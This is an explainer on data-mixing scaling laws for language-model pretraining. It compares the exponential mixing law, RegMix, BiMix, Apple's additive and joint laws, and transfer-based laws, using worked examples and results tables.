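Suppose a corpus contains only code and web text, and the loss on code has c = 2.0, k = 1.0 and t = (−1.0, −0.2). At weights (0.5, 0.5) the exponent is −0.5 − 0.1 = −0.6, and the loss is 2.0 + e^−0.6 = 2.549. At (0.8, 0.2) the exponent is −0.8 − 0.04 = −0.84, and the loss is 2.432.

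For a single held-out domain, the formula always favours putting the whole token budget into the training domain with the lowest t. Pure code would give a loss of 2.368. A balanced mixture can come out best only when the target is an average over several domains. Suppose the loss on web text has the same c and k but the opposite coefficients, t = (−0.2, −1.0):

| Weights (code, web) | Loss on code | Loss on web text | Average |
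|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.549 | 2.549 | 2.549 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 2.432 | 2.698 | 2.565 |
| (1.0, 0.0) | 2.368 | 2.819 | 2.593 |

Ye and colleagues interpret a negative t_ij to mean that domain j lowers the loss on domain i (transfer, when the two domains differ), and a positive t_ij to mean that it raises the loss (interference). The signs need care because, as with the linear formula for mixtures, only the differences between coefficients can be estimated. In the example, t = (−0.4, 0.4) with k = 0.549 gives the same predictions as t = (−1.0, −0.2) with k = 1.0, but web text appears to interfere with code in the first version and to help slightly in the second.

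Ye and colleagues also fitted the formula to five broad groups of domains in the Pile. Most of the coefficients between different groups were close to zero, so the loss on a group depended mainly on that group's own share. But dialogue lowered the loss on internet text, and symbolic data (code and mathematics) raised the loss on prose.

The formula needs a separate fit for each held-out domain, but developers often care about a validation set with an unknown composition. For these cases, Ye and colleagues assume that the set consists of 30 hidden domains and fit their proportions together with the other coefficients. With seven training domains, they fit about 300 coefficients to 20 mixtures. They average many such fits for stability and note that the model is equivalent to a small neural network, so the version they use in practice is much more complex than the formula suggests.

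### Predicting a larger run

The best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one. Ye and colleagues compared 20 mixtures across model sizes and run lengths, and found only 10 or 11 that stayed in the same order throughout. They therefore predict the large model's loss on each mixture first, and fit the mixing law to those predictions:

1. Train models of 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters on each of 20 mixtures, for 30,000 steps (30 billion tokens).
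2. For each model and mixture, fit a power law to the loss curve and extend it to 100,000 steps.
3. For each mixture, fit a power law in model size to those results and extend it to 1 billion parameters.
4. Fit the mixing law to the 20 predicted losses and search for the weights with the lowest loss.

Data Mixing Laws reports that fitting the full Chinchilla formula, which covers model size and training tokens together, was unstable. In separate checks on three mixtures, the law for training steps had an average error of 0.02 when extended from 30,000 to 100,000 steps, and the law for model size had an error of 0.003 when extended from 305 to 410 million parameters.

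The main test used RedPajama, a public corpus with seven domains, and measured loss on held-out text from the Pile. The table compares RedPajama's default mixture with the one the method produced. The paper's chart shows the books share as 93.75%, but the shares add up to 100% only if it is 9.4%.

| Domain | Default | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 67.0% | 12.5% |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 15.0% | 25.0% |
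| arXiv | 2.5% | 25.0% |
| GitHub | 4.5% | 14.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| Books | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 1.6% |

A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of the chosen mixture matched the default model's final loss after 73% of the steps. The step law predicts that the default model would have needed 48% more steps to match the new model's final loss, though nobody trained it that long. The chosen mixture also gave a lower loss than two mixtures from DoReMi and two from DoGE, another method that relies on a proxy model.

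The comparison favours Ye and colleagues' method because it fits its weights to the Pile validation data, which DoReMi doesn't use. One of the DoGE mixtures also targeted the Pile, but it still did worse. Much of the gain may come from making RedPajama more like the Pile, which contains far more papers and code. The paper reports only loss, so it is unclear whether the model improved on any benchmark.

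The savings don't include the computation used for the search. Ye and colleagues estimate that their method would need an extra 1/50 to 1/5 of the computation of the final run, if the small runs for each mixture used 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the final run. In this experiment the small runs were much larger relative to the final run, and by the paper's own formula they took about 5.7 times as much computation as training the 1-billion-parameter model once.

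The formula also worked for a model that had already finished pretraining. Ye and colleagues continued training a 70-million-parameter model on four mixtures of the Pile and Python code, and used the fitted formula to find the share of Python that would leave the loss on the Pile unchanged. A model trained with that share improved on Python while its loss on the Pile stayed the same.

### RegMix: a regression on hundreds of tiny models

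In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use far smaller models and assume no particular formula. They trained 512 models of 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each, with mixtures of 17 Pile domains drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution. They then fitted a regression that predicts a chosen target, in their case the loss on Pile-CC, from the 17 weights. Predicting the results for a million simulated mixtures takes under 10 seconds on an ordinary processor. They averaged the 100 with the best predictions to get the mixture for the large model.

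RegMix compares two regressions, a linear formula and LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and can therefore capture thresholds and interactions. It tests them on 64 models of 1 billion parameters, each trained on 25 billion tokens with a new mixture. The rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.88 for the linear formula and 0.97 for LightGBM. Training more models improved predictions more than training each one for longer. With 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each, predictions were better than with 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each.

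RegMix assumes rank invariance, meaning that mixtures keep the same order as models and token budgets grow, instead of using a scaling law for size or run length. The correlation of 0.97 supports this assumption up to 1 billion parameters. It partly conflicts with the changes in order that Ye and colleagues saw, but a correlation over widely varying mixtures stays high if good mixtures still rank above bad ones, even when mixtures with similar losses swap places. The order among the best mixtures matters most when choosing one.

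Changing only the mixture also led to large differences among the 64 models on some benchmarks. Accuracy on Lambada ranged from 18.9% to 33.5%, a gap of 14.6 percentage points. The gap was 10.4 points on HellaSwag but only 1.5 on Social IQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. The lowest Lambada score came from a mixture with 3% Pile-CC and 40% biomedical papers, and the highest came from one with 50% Pile-CC. The true gaps are probably a bit smaller, since these are the extremes of 64 noisy scores. Few developers would train on a mixture as lopsided as the worst one.

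Liu, Zheng and colleagues found that the loss on Pile-CC had the strongest correlation with most benchmarks, and its correlation with HellaSwag was close to 1. They had expected the loss on Wikipedia to be the best guide to downstream performance, because many benchmarks draw on Wikipedia. They suggest that Pile-CC was the better guide because web text covers more topics. Most of the benchmarks test common sense or reading, though, and the team left out harder tests such as MMLU and grade-school mathematics because models of this size score near chance on them.

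The final mixture was 87% Pile-CC, 6% chat logs and 2% biomedical abstracts, with no code. The table compares it with three alternatives using 1-billion-parameter models. The last column gives averages over five runs on a second set of benchmarks.

| Mixture | Pile-CC share | Average accuracy, 14 benchmarks | Average accuracy, 9 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile's own weights | 14% | 45.1% | 39.5% |
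| DoReMi | 74% | 46.8% | 41.1% |
| Pile-CC only | 100% | 46.8% | 41.2% |
| RegMix | 87% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

RegMix needed about a tenth of DoReMi's computation. But training on Pile-CC alone gives most of the gain without a search. RegMix's remaining lead over Pile-CC, 0.3 points in the last column, is about the size of the variation between runs (0.2 to 0.3). At 7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the RegMix mixture still beat the Pile's own weights on most tasks.

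RegMix put 87% of the tokens into web text, while Data Mixing Laws cut RedPajama's web share from 82% to 37.5%. The results are compatible because RegMix minimised the loss on web pages and Data Mixing Laws minimised it on the whole Pile. The choice of which loss to minimise can matter more than the choice of formula used to predict it.

### BiMix: a law in each domain's own share

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, propose a third form, in which the loss on a domain depends only on that domain's share r_i and the number of training steps s:

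L_i = (A_i / r_i^α_i) × (B_i / s^β_i + C_i)

The second bracket is a standard scaling law for training steps. The first factor lowers the whole loss curve as the domain's share grows. If α is 0.05, doubling a domain's share lowers its loss by 3.4% at every step, regardless of which other domains' shares shrink. The full law has five coefficients per domain, or 110 for the 22 domains of the Pile. Ye and colleagues' formula would need 528 for the Pile at each token budget.

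Ge and colleagues trained models of 280 million parameters for 200,000 steps, about 100 billion tokens, and measured the loss every 5 billion tokens. The law predicted the final loss with a mean relative error (MRE) below 0.2%, but this was an easy test because they held out only the last measurement, 5 billion tokens after the previous one. In a harder test, they fitted the law to four mixtures and predicted the losses for two others. The average R² was about 0.97 on the Pile, with 0.79 for the worst domain, and 0.99 on SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. A high R² is also easy to get here, because it covers the whole training curve and most of the variation it explains is the ordinary fall in loss during training, not the difference between mixtures.

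Ge and colleagues chose the four mixtures with a rule that needs no training. They measured how unpredictable each domain's text is, for example by how hard it is to guess a token from the one before it, and gave more weight to less predictable domains. All four mixtures led to lower perplexity than the default mixture.

Ge and colleagues then used the fitted law to choose a mixture for models of 1 billion parameters. On the Pile, models trained on this mixture performed about as well as those trained on RegMix's mixture on three question-answering and word-prediction tasks. On SlimPajama, the model trained on the chosen mixture matched the default model's perplexity after 80,000 steps, while a mixture from Ye and colleagues took 160,000. If that was the RedPajama mixture, which Ye and colleagues had fitted to the Pile, the comparison is unfair to it. DoReMi was also at a disadvantage on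 the Pile, because the weights Ge and colleagues took from its released results gave Pile-CC only 14%, not the 61% in the DoReMi paper.

### A simple formula or a flexible regression

| | Exponential law | RegMix | BiMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | All mixture weights | All mixture weights | The domain's own weight and training steps |
| Mixtures in the main fit | 20, each at four model sizes | 512 | 4 |
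| Transfer between domains | Yes | Yes | No |
| Longer runs | Separate scaling law | Assumes the ranking stays the same | Part of the formula |
| Larger models | Separate scaling law | Assumes the ranking stays the same | Not modelled |

Liu, Zheng and colleagues argue that a domain's loss doesn't follow a clean law as its weight in the mixture changes. They plotted the logarithm of each domain's loss against its weight for all their tiny models. A power law would give a straight line. The plot for synthetic mathematics problems was close to straight, but for most domains, including Pile-CC, models trained with the same domain weight had quite different losses.

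The plot is good evidence against BiMix, which predicts a straight line for every domain. It is little evidence for or against Ye and colleagues' formula, in which the loss on a domain depends on every domain's weight. Under that formula, two models trained on 30% web text can have different losses on web text if the other 70% of their data differs. BiMix's own plots do look straight, but each shows only six mixtures, and the shares never reached zero. The models in those plots were also 280 times larger than the RegMix models, so size may explain part of the disagreement.

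An experiment could test BiMix by holding one domain at, say, 15% of the mixture and changing only what fills the rest. BiMix predicts that the loss on that domain would stay the same. Ye and colleagues found near-zero coefficients between most groups, which suggests that this prediction is often roughly right. But BiMix can't represent effects like symbolic data's interference with prose, which a developer would want to know about.

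Comparing the exponential law with a flexible regression such as LightGBM requires using the same runs for both. The exponential law would be the better choice when few runs are available if it predicted new mixtures more accurately from 20 or 30 runs. Stable coefficients across model sizes would also make it more convincing. LightGBM would be the better choice if its errors kept shrinking over hundreds of runs while the exponential law's errors levelled off, because that would mean the law misses real thresholds or interactions. Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared LightGBM only with a linear formula, so their 512 runs don't show whether it predicts better than the exponential law.

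Methods must also be tested on the mixtures they pick. Chen, Hu and colleagues found that exponential formulas fit well, but Ye and colleagues' method was among those that failed to beat equal weights consistently. A formula can be accurate on average and still be wrong near the optimum, where the loss differs least between mixtures. The number of small runs may explain much of the dispute, since *Olmix* (2026), a later comparison, found that the best kind of regression depends on that number.

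## Apple's joint law for mixture, model size and token count

Ye and colleagues needed separate scaling laws to extrapolate to a larger model, and RegMix assumes that the ranking of mixtures stays the same as models grow. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), most of them at Apple, instead combine mixture weights, model size and token budget in a single formula. They proposed two versions, which differ on whether the best mixture changes as models grow.

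### The additive law

The simpler version adds a term for the mixture to the standard scaling law:

L = E + 1/(C_1 w_1^g_1 + ... + C_n w_n^g_n) + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the held-out loss on one target domain, and w_i is the mixture weight of training domain i. C_i describes how useful domain i is for the target, and g_i describes how quickly its returns diminish. The other terms are those of the Chinchilla formula. Each target needs its own fit, with 5 + 2n coefficients for n training domains, or 19 coefficients for seven domains. The target can be any text, including text outside the training corpus.

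If g_i is below 1, doubling a domain's share less than doubles its contribution. The best mixture for a single target can then contain several domains, which the exponential formula never allows. Suppose two domains have C = (2, 1) and g = 0.5 for both. Training only on the more useful domain gives a mixture term of 1/2 = 0.5. An even split gives 0.471, and the best split, 80% to 20%, gives 0.447.

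The mixture term contains neither N nor D. If two models have the same size and token count but different mixtures, E, A/N^a and B/D^b cancel in the difference between their losses, which then depends only on the mixture weights. If one mixture's loss is 0.05 lower than another's at 400 million parameters, it is also 0.05 lower at 7 billion. The best mixture is therefore the same at every scale, including for an average over several targets, because the terms cancel in each one. This is a stronger assumption than RegMix's, which allows the gaps between mixtures to change. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe the mixture as shifting the "loss floor" without changing how fast the loss improves with scale.

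### The joint law

The other version replaces the constants A and B with functions of the weights:

A(w) = (P_1 w_1 + ... + P_n w_n)^p

B(w) = (Q_1 w_1 + ... + Q_n w_n)^q

Some mixtures can now benefit more than others from extra parameters or extra tokens. Suppose two mixtures, X and Y, have the same B. X has a mixture term of 0.30 and A = 0.20, and Y has a mixture term of 0.20 and A = 0.30. With a = 0.5 and N in billions, the mixture and size terms add up as follows:

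| Model size | Mixture X | Mixture Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 | 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80 |
| 1 billion | 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 |
| 4 billion | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 |

Mixture X is better for small models and mixture Y for large ones. The size term shrinks as model size N grows, so it matters less which mixture has the lower A. If N and the token count D both grow without limit, only the mixture term remains and the best mixture approaches a fixed limit, which is different from the limit it approaches if only one of them grows.

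The joint law has 5 + 4n coefficients for n domains, or 33 for seven. It contains the additive law as a special case. If every P_i equals A and p = 1, the sum is A because the weights add up to one, and the same goes for B. A properly fitted joint law therefore can't do worse than the additive law on the runs used for fitting, but it can do worse on new runs because the extra coefficients may fit noise.

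### Predictions for larger models

The main language experiment used the seven domains of SlimPajama. The team fitted the laws to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and then tested them on larger ones:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Mixtures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 4–20 billion | 60 | Fitting |
| 834 million | 7–26 billion | 40 | Fitting |
| 1.1 billion | 7–36 billion | 40 | Fitting |
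| 1.4 billion | 13–46 billion | 20 | Fitting |
| 3 billion | 20–100 billion | 4 | Testing |
| 7 billion | 150 billion | 1 | Testing |

These runs used a constant learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. With a constant rate, a checkpoint after 10 billion tokens is equivalent to the end of a 10-billion-token run, so each run gives losses for many token budgets.

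The table gives the MRE for each target domain. The errors on new runs come from the 3-billion-parameter models; there is no per-domain breakdown for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Target domain | Additive, fitting runs | Joint, fitting runs | Additive, 3 billion | Joint, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.29% | 0.24% | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.51% | 0.38% | 0.36% | 0.47% |
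| Common Crawl | 0.29% | 0.24% | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Books | 0.29% | 0.24% | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| GitHub | 0.65% | 0.54% | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| arXiv | 0.50% | 0.39% | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Wikipedia | 0.92% | 0.57% | 4.45% | 2.09% |
| Average | 0.49% | 0.37% | 1.39% | 1.30% |

On the larger models, the additive law is more accurate for five of the seven domains, but the joint law has the lower average error because of Wikipedia alone. Without Wikipedia, the average error is 0.89% for the additive law and 1.17% for the joint law. The experiment therefore doesn't settle which law is better, or whether the best mixture changes with scale.

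A law that overestimates every loss by 4% still ranks the mixtures correctly, but errors of 0.5% in different directions can reverse the order of two good mixtures. Four mixtures at 3 billion parameters are too few to check the ranking.

In a further experiment by Shukor and colleagues on four domains of the Pile, the joint law was more accurate than the additive law for every domain. Its average error at 1.3 billion parameters was 0.90%, against 1.26% for the additive law. The joint law may have done better here because four domains need fewer coefficients than seven and the team had data from 84 mixtures. At a fixed model size and token count, the mixture term also predicted unseen Pile mixtures with errors of 0.12% to 0.19%, against 0.21% to 0.44% for the exponential formula.

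The team also tried letting the exponents a and b depend on the weights. On SlimPajama this lowered the average error from 1.30% to 1.21%, but on models trained on both text and images it raised the error from 0.58% to 0.60%. They kept the two simpler laws.

### Ten to twenty mixtures

To find out how many mixtures a fit needs, Shukor and colleagues fitted the laws to random subsets of their mixtures and measured the error on the rest. The error stopped improving at about 10 mixtures with four Pile domains and at about 20 with six and eight. With very few mixtures, the additive law had a slightly lower error than the joint law because it has fewer coefficients to estimate.

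The paper's figure of 10 to 20 runs holds only at a single model size. In the four-domain test, each mixture needs a run at every model size in the fit, so 10 mixtures require several times that many runs. The six- and eight-domain tests used one model size for both fitting and testing, so they show that 20 mixtures are enough to predict results for other mixtures at that size, but they don't test predictions for larger models. For eight domains, 20 mixtures is close to the minimum, since the mixture term alone has 16 coefficients.

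### Four models of 7 billion parameters

The team then used the additive law to choose two mixtures for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 150 billion tokens. One minimised the predicted average loss over the seven training domains, and the other minimised the predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset of instructions and responses that was not in the training corpus. They compared these with SlimPajama's default mixture and with equal weights, using one run for each.

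| | Default | Equal weights | Tuned to average loss | Tuned to OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 52.2% | 14.3% | 12.1% | 36.9% |
| C4 | 26.7% | 14.3% | 25.1% | 27.8% |
| GitHub | 5.2% | 14.3% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
| arXiv | 4.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 9.4% |
| Books | 4.2% | 14.3% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Wikipedia | 3.8% | 14.3% | 17.0% | 1.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 3.3% | 14.3% | 17.9% | 13.5% |
| MMLU score | 25 | 30 | 32 | 37 |
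| CORE score (median over a set of benchmarks) | 52 | 53 | 56 | 58 |

Each tuned mixture had the lowest loss on its own target. The mixture tuned to OpenHermes also had the highest median on CORE and the highest score on MMLU, 12 points above the default mixture. The default model scored 25 on MMLU, which is what guessing would give, since each question has four options. But the OpenHermes mixture did not beat all the alternatives on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions.

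Equal weights aren't the best training mixture even when the target is the plain average over the seven domains. In the law fitted to four Pile domains, the best training mixture matched the target only when the target was a single domain. One reason is that domains differ in how much they lower the loss on other domains, and those that lower it more deserve extra weight.

The OpenHermes mixture is a more demanding test than the fitting runs because it also extrapolates to domain weights outside the fitted range. According to the paper, each domain made up at least 10% of every fitting mixture, so none of the seven could exceed 40%. For OpenHermes, the law's best share of Wikipedia was zero, which the team raised to 1% by hand, and three other domains fell below 10%. The model still did well, but the comparison was with a default mixture and equal weights, neither of which anyone had tuned.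 The result therefore shows that the law finds a good mixture, but not necessarily the best one.

### How far the extrapolation holds

The 7-billion-parameter model is five times as large as the largest model in the fit and was trained on about three times as many tokens. The fitting runs took about 2.5 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, while one 7-billion-parameter run took 6.3 × 10^21. With the same computation, the team could have tried four mixtures directly at full size. Cutting the fit to 20 mixtures at each of the four sizes would still take as much computation as about two and a half full-size runs. The method saves computation only for much larger target models. A run the size of Chinchilla's takes about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, so the fitting runs would add only 4%. But that model would be 50 times as large as any in the fit, and the experiment provides little evidence of how well the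 law predicts at that scale.

In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), Li, Gu and Zhang tested Shukor and colleagues' laws at a larger scale, though for a later stage of training. At 55 billion parameters, a mixture from the laws had a weighted benchmark score of 0.526, compared with 0.496 for a mixture designed by hand.

The constant learning rate seems to be a minor problem. Shukor and colleagues repeated the four-domain Pile experiment on 25 mixtures with a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the rate during training. At 1.3 billion parameters, the average error was 0.76% for the additive law and 0.54% for the joint law, both lower than with a constant rate. The additive law's best weights differed by at most two percentage points between the two schedules. The four 7-billion-parameter runs also used a cosine schedule, although their mixtures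 came from a law fitted to constant-rate runs.

The evidence is mixed on whether the best mixture changes with scale. For models trained on text and images, the best mixture predicted by the joint law had a larger share of text for larger models, and a smaller share of documents that interleave text and images for larger token budgets. But at sizes up to 8 billion parameters, mixtures from the additive and joint laws produced about equally good models.

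*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) independently tests the additive law against its own formula, in which domains compete for a model's limited capacity and the loss on each domain also falls as the model reads more of that domain's text. On RegMix's 64 models of 1 billion parameters, this formula predicted the losses on 17 Pile domains with an average error of 1.53%, compared with 2.21% for the additive law and 6.99% for the exponential formula.

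The Apple researchers also fitted both laws to models of 200 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens, and used them to choose a mixture of four domains for 700 million parameters and 16 billion tokens. The joint law's mixture for the larger scale led to a lower loss than both the additive law's mixture and the joint law's own mixture for the smaller scale. The second comparison is better evidence that the best mixture had changed with scale, because the same law produced both mixtures and only the scale differed.

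On SlimPajama, Apple's researchers fitted their joint law to models of 122 million parameters and used it to choose a mixture for 1 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens. That mixture matched the average-loss mixture from the additive law, which had been fitted to models as large as 1.4 billion parameters. So the additive law may work well enough near the scales it was fitted on, even if the best mixture changes at scales further away.

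Both of Shukor and colleagues' laws assume that text never repeats, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for scarce, high-quality sources. Cerebras' *SlimPajama* (2023) reports that the corpus has 627 billion tokens, so the default shares imply about 24 billion tokens of Wikipedia and 21 billion of Stack Exchange. In Shukor and colleagues' 150-billion-token runs, the average-loss mixture already called for more than that, 25.5 billion and 26.9 billion. At 1.5 trillion tokens, a model trained on the same mixture would see Wikipedia about 11 times and Stack Exchange about 13 times, and the law would count every repeat as new text.

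In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, a later Apple team (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this assumption. In more than 2,000 runs, they mixed a small target dataset, such as 50 million tokens of German, with plentiful general text. Their law gives repeated tokens less and less value, and they compared it with a version that, like the earlier laws, treats repeats as new. They calculated how many tokens a developer would waste by following each formula instead of using the best mixture in their runs. The median waste was 88% for the version that ignores repetition and 26% for the new law. The largest model in those runs had only 805 million parameters.

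## Which domains help which benchmarks: a law fitted to 52 open models

The coefficients of a mixing law describe transfer between domains, but they have no natural unit. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured transfer as an amount of data. They pretrained models on English text, then fine-tuned them, which means they continued training them on a smaller dataset, in this case Python code. They measured the loss on held-out Python and worked out how much Python a model of the same size would need to reach that loss without pretraining. The effective data transferred is that amount minus the Python used in fine-tuning. If a pretrained model needs 1 million characters of Python and a fresh one needs 50 million to reach the same loss, the pretraining was equivalent to 49 million characters of Python.

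When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

D_T = k × D_F^x × N^y

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F the amount of fine-tuning data (both in characters) and N the number of parameters. The constants k, x and y depend on the two domains. The last column shows the formula's result for a model of 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters.

| Pretraining corpus | k | x | y | Effective data transferred |
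|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 140 million characters |
| Half text, half code in languages other than Python | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 | 550 million characters |

For the text-only case, the paper's chart shows about 1,000 times the fine-tuning data, or 300 million characters, so the formula is off by about a factor of two. A model ten times as large gains 2.4 times as much from pretraining on either corpus. But pretraining can also hurt. Models of 1 million parameters with more than 100 million characters of Python did better when they trained on Python from the start.

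Researchers still use this measure. For example, *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) applies it to transfer from language to time-series forecasting. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Barnett, 2024) instead estimates how much of the target's loss would remain after unlimited pretraining, using the formula L = (A/p^a + G)/f^b + E, where p is the number of pretraining steps and f the amount of fine-tuning data. G, the transfer gap, is the part that more pretraining can't remove. In 750 fine-tuning runs on a 2.8-billion-parameter model pretrained on the Pile, G was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers, 0.55 for the genome of a house cat and 2.57 for an invented encyclopedia. Barnett attributes the genome's low G to how little a model can learn from it, so a small gap doesn't always mean that the pretraining text was useful.

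Both studies measured only loss, which can improve while translations get worse. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, measured both, using 3-billion-parameter models pretrained on different languages and then fine-tuned. When the pretraining text was half English and half French, more of it improved both the loss and the English-to-French translations. When it was all English, more text kept lowering the loss, but beyond a certain point the translations sometimes got worse. This happened only with the smaller fine-tuning sets, of 42 and 210 million tokens, and it didn't happen for English to German or Romanian.

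### Fine-tuning is not mixing

Fine-tuning trains the model on the target domain alone, after pretraining, and uses those tokens in addition to the pretraining budget. In a mixture, each Python token replaces a token of other text, and the model trains on both throughout.

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained 135-million-parameter models on a music dataset exactly once, mixing part of it into pretraining and saving the rest for a separate stage afterwards. The more music they mixed into pretraining, the higher the loss on music at the end of the separate stage. But when they then fine-tuned the models on chemistry, those that had seen more music during pretraining forgot less of it.

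Mixing specialised text into pretraining can also beat fine-tuning alone immediately if the text is repeated. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a team at DatologyAI mixed 300 million tokens of specialised text into pretraining, repeated up to 33 times, then fine-tuned on the same text. The final loss on that text was 0.8% to 2.0% lower than with fine-tuning alone. So effective data transferred, which is measured through fine-tuning, can't determine how many tokens a domain should get in a mixture.

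Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured transfer within mixtures of languages rather than domains. They trained a model on 42 billion tokens of one language, then counted the tokens that a half-and-half mixture with a second language needed to reach the same loss. To get a score, they divided that count by 42 billion and subtracted the result from 2. A mixture that needs 84 billion tokens scores 0, because the second language neither helped nor hurt, and one that needs 63 billion scores 0.5. The second language hurt in most pairs, and the average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't.

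### A law in which the mixture changes the rate of learning

Measuring every pair of domains this way takes many runs. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, instead use models that other people have already trained and whose developers published the mixtures. Their law builds on the standard scaling law in three steps:

1. Each benchmark has its own rate at which more data lowers the loss.
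2. Each training domain raises or lowers that rate.
3. Some pairs of domains add or subtract a further effect when both are in the corpus.

The first two steps give the first-order formula. In the notation of the standard law, it is:

L_j = E_j + A_j/N^a_j + (B_j/D^b_j) × (w_1 D)^(−s_j1 w_1) × ... × (w_n D)^(−s_jn w_n)

L_j is the loss on benchmark j, and w_k is the mixture weight of domain k, so w_k D is the number of tokens from that domain. The other symbols mean the same as in the standard law, but each benchmark has its own constants, and the data term B/D^b now depends on the mixture. The coefficient s_jk describes the effect of domain k on benchmark j. Tokens from the domain lower the loss faster than the benchmark's baseline rate if s_jk is positive, which the paper calls synergy, and more slowly if it is negative, which the paper calls interference.

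Collecting the powers of D gives the mixture's overall data exponent, b_j + s_j1 w_1 + ... + s_jn w_n. Suppose a benchmark has b_j = 0.3, with coefficients of +0.4 for code and −0.2 for web text. With 20% code and 80% web text, the exponent is 0.3 + 0.08 − 0.16 = 0.22, and ten times as much data reduces the data term by 40%. With equal shares, the exponent is 0.40, and ten times as much data reduces the term by 60%. In Shukor and colleagues' additive law, the gap between two mixtures does not depend on the number of training tokens.

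The formula has no diminishing returns. Each domain's term grows slightly faster than its weight, so for any one benchmark the best mixture always uses as much as possible of the domain with the highest coefficient. Any limit on a domain's share has to be set separately.

The third step, the second-order law, adds one coefficient for each pair of domains and uses it for all benchmarks. A pair's effect depends on the scarcer of the two domains and is zero if either is missing. The law multiplies this effect by the sum of the two domains' own coefficients for the benchmark, so a pair with a positive coefficient helps on benchmarks where that sum is positive and hurts where it is negative.

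### The 52 models and the fit

The models have between 70 million and 20 billion parameters. Thirty are small models that Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained for *DataDecide*, some on a corpus with code, mathematics or another part removed. The other 22 come from five families: Pythia, GPT-Neo and its successors, OpenLLaMA, OLMo and RedPajama-INCITE. Hamidieh and colleagues sorted the training text into eight domains (books, code, encyclopedias, legal text, mathematics, question-and-answer sites, science and web pages) and tested the models on 11 benchmarks.

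More than half the models solved no problems on HumanEval, and more than half solved none on MBPP, another set of Python problems. For these and three other benchmarks with open-ended answers, the team instead measured bits per byte on the correct answer. They then ranked the models on each benchmark and mapped the ranks onto a bell curve, which put all the benchmarks on the same scale. This makes the fit less sensitive to outliers, but the law predicts a model's position among the 52 rather than its loss.

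They fitted the law to four fifths of the models and predicted the rest, holding out a different fifth each time. The table gives the R² on the held-out models.

| | Size and tokens only | With the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| MBPP | 0.20 | 0.88 |

The gain is largest on these coding benchmarks, and the median over all 11 is 0.906. Adding the pair effects raises the median only to 0.912 and lowers the mean from 0.906 to 0.903, so the evidence that pairs matter is weak.

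The team also refitted the earlier mixing laws to the same models. With model size and token count added as inputs, Ye and colleagues' exponential law has a median R² of 0.910, about the same as the new laws, but it does much worse on its weakest benchmark (0.554, against 0.874 for the first-order law). Apple's additive law has a median of 0.847. These results are weak evidence of how the older laws perform on the controlled runs they were designed for.

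### Code and mathematics help coding, books don't

The table gives the first-order coefficients for the three benchmarks that the team later used for validation: HumanEval, GSM8K (word problems) and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Training domain | HumanEval | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.34 | +0.67 | +0.31 |
| Code | +0.47 | +0.19 | +0.88 |
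| Question-and-answer sites | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.14 |
| Science | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Web pages | −0.45 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| Encyclopedias | −0.69 | +0.24 | −0.10 |
| Books | −0.90 | −0.67 | −0.32 |

MBPP shows the same pattern as HumanEval, with coefficients of +1.44 for mathematics and +0.59 for code. The largest pair coefficients are for code with science (+2.55) and code with mathematics (+2.40), and the clearest negative one is for mathematics with books.

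As in the exponential law, the signs of the coefficients should be interpreted carefully, because adding a constant to every domain's coefficient has almost the same effect as raising the baseline rate b_j. To limit this ambiguity, Hamidieh and colleagues penalise values of b_j far from those of a standard scaling law. The difference between the coefficients for code and books is still more reliable than the sign of either, and a negative coefficient doesn't mean that a model would do better if the domain were deleted and not replaced.

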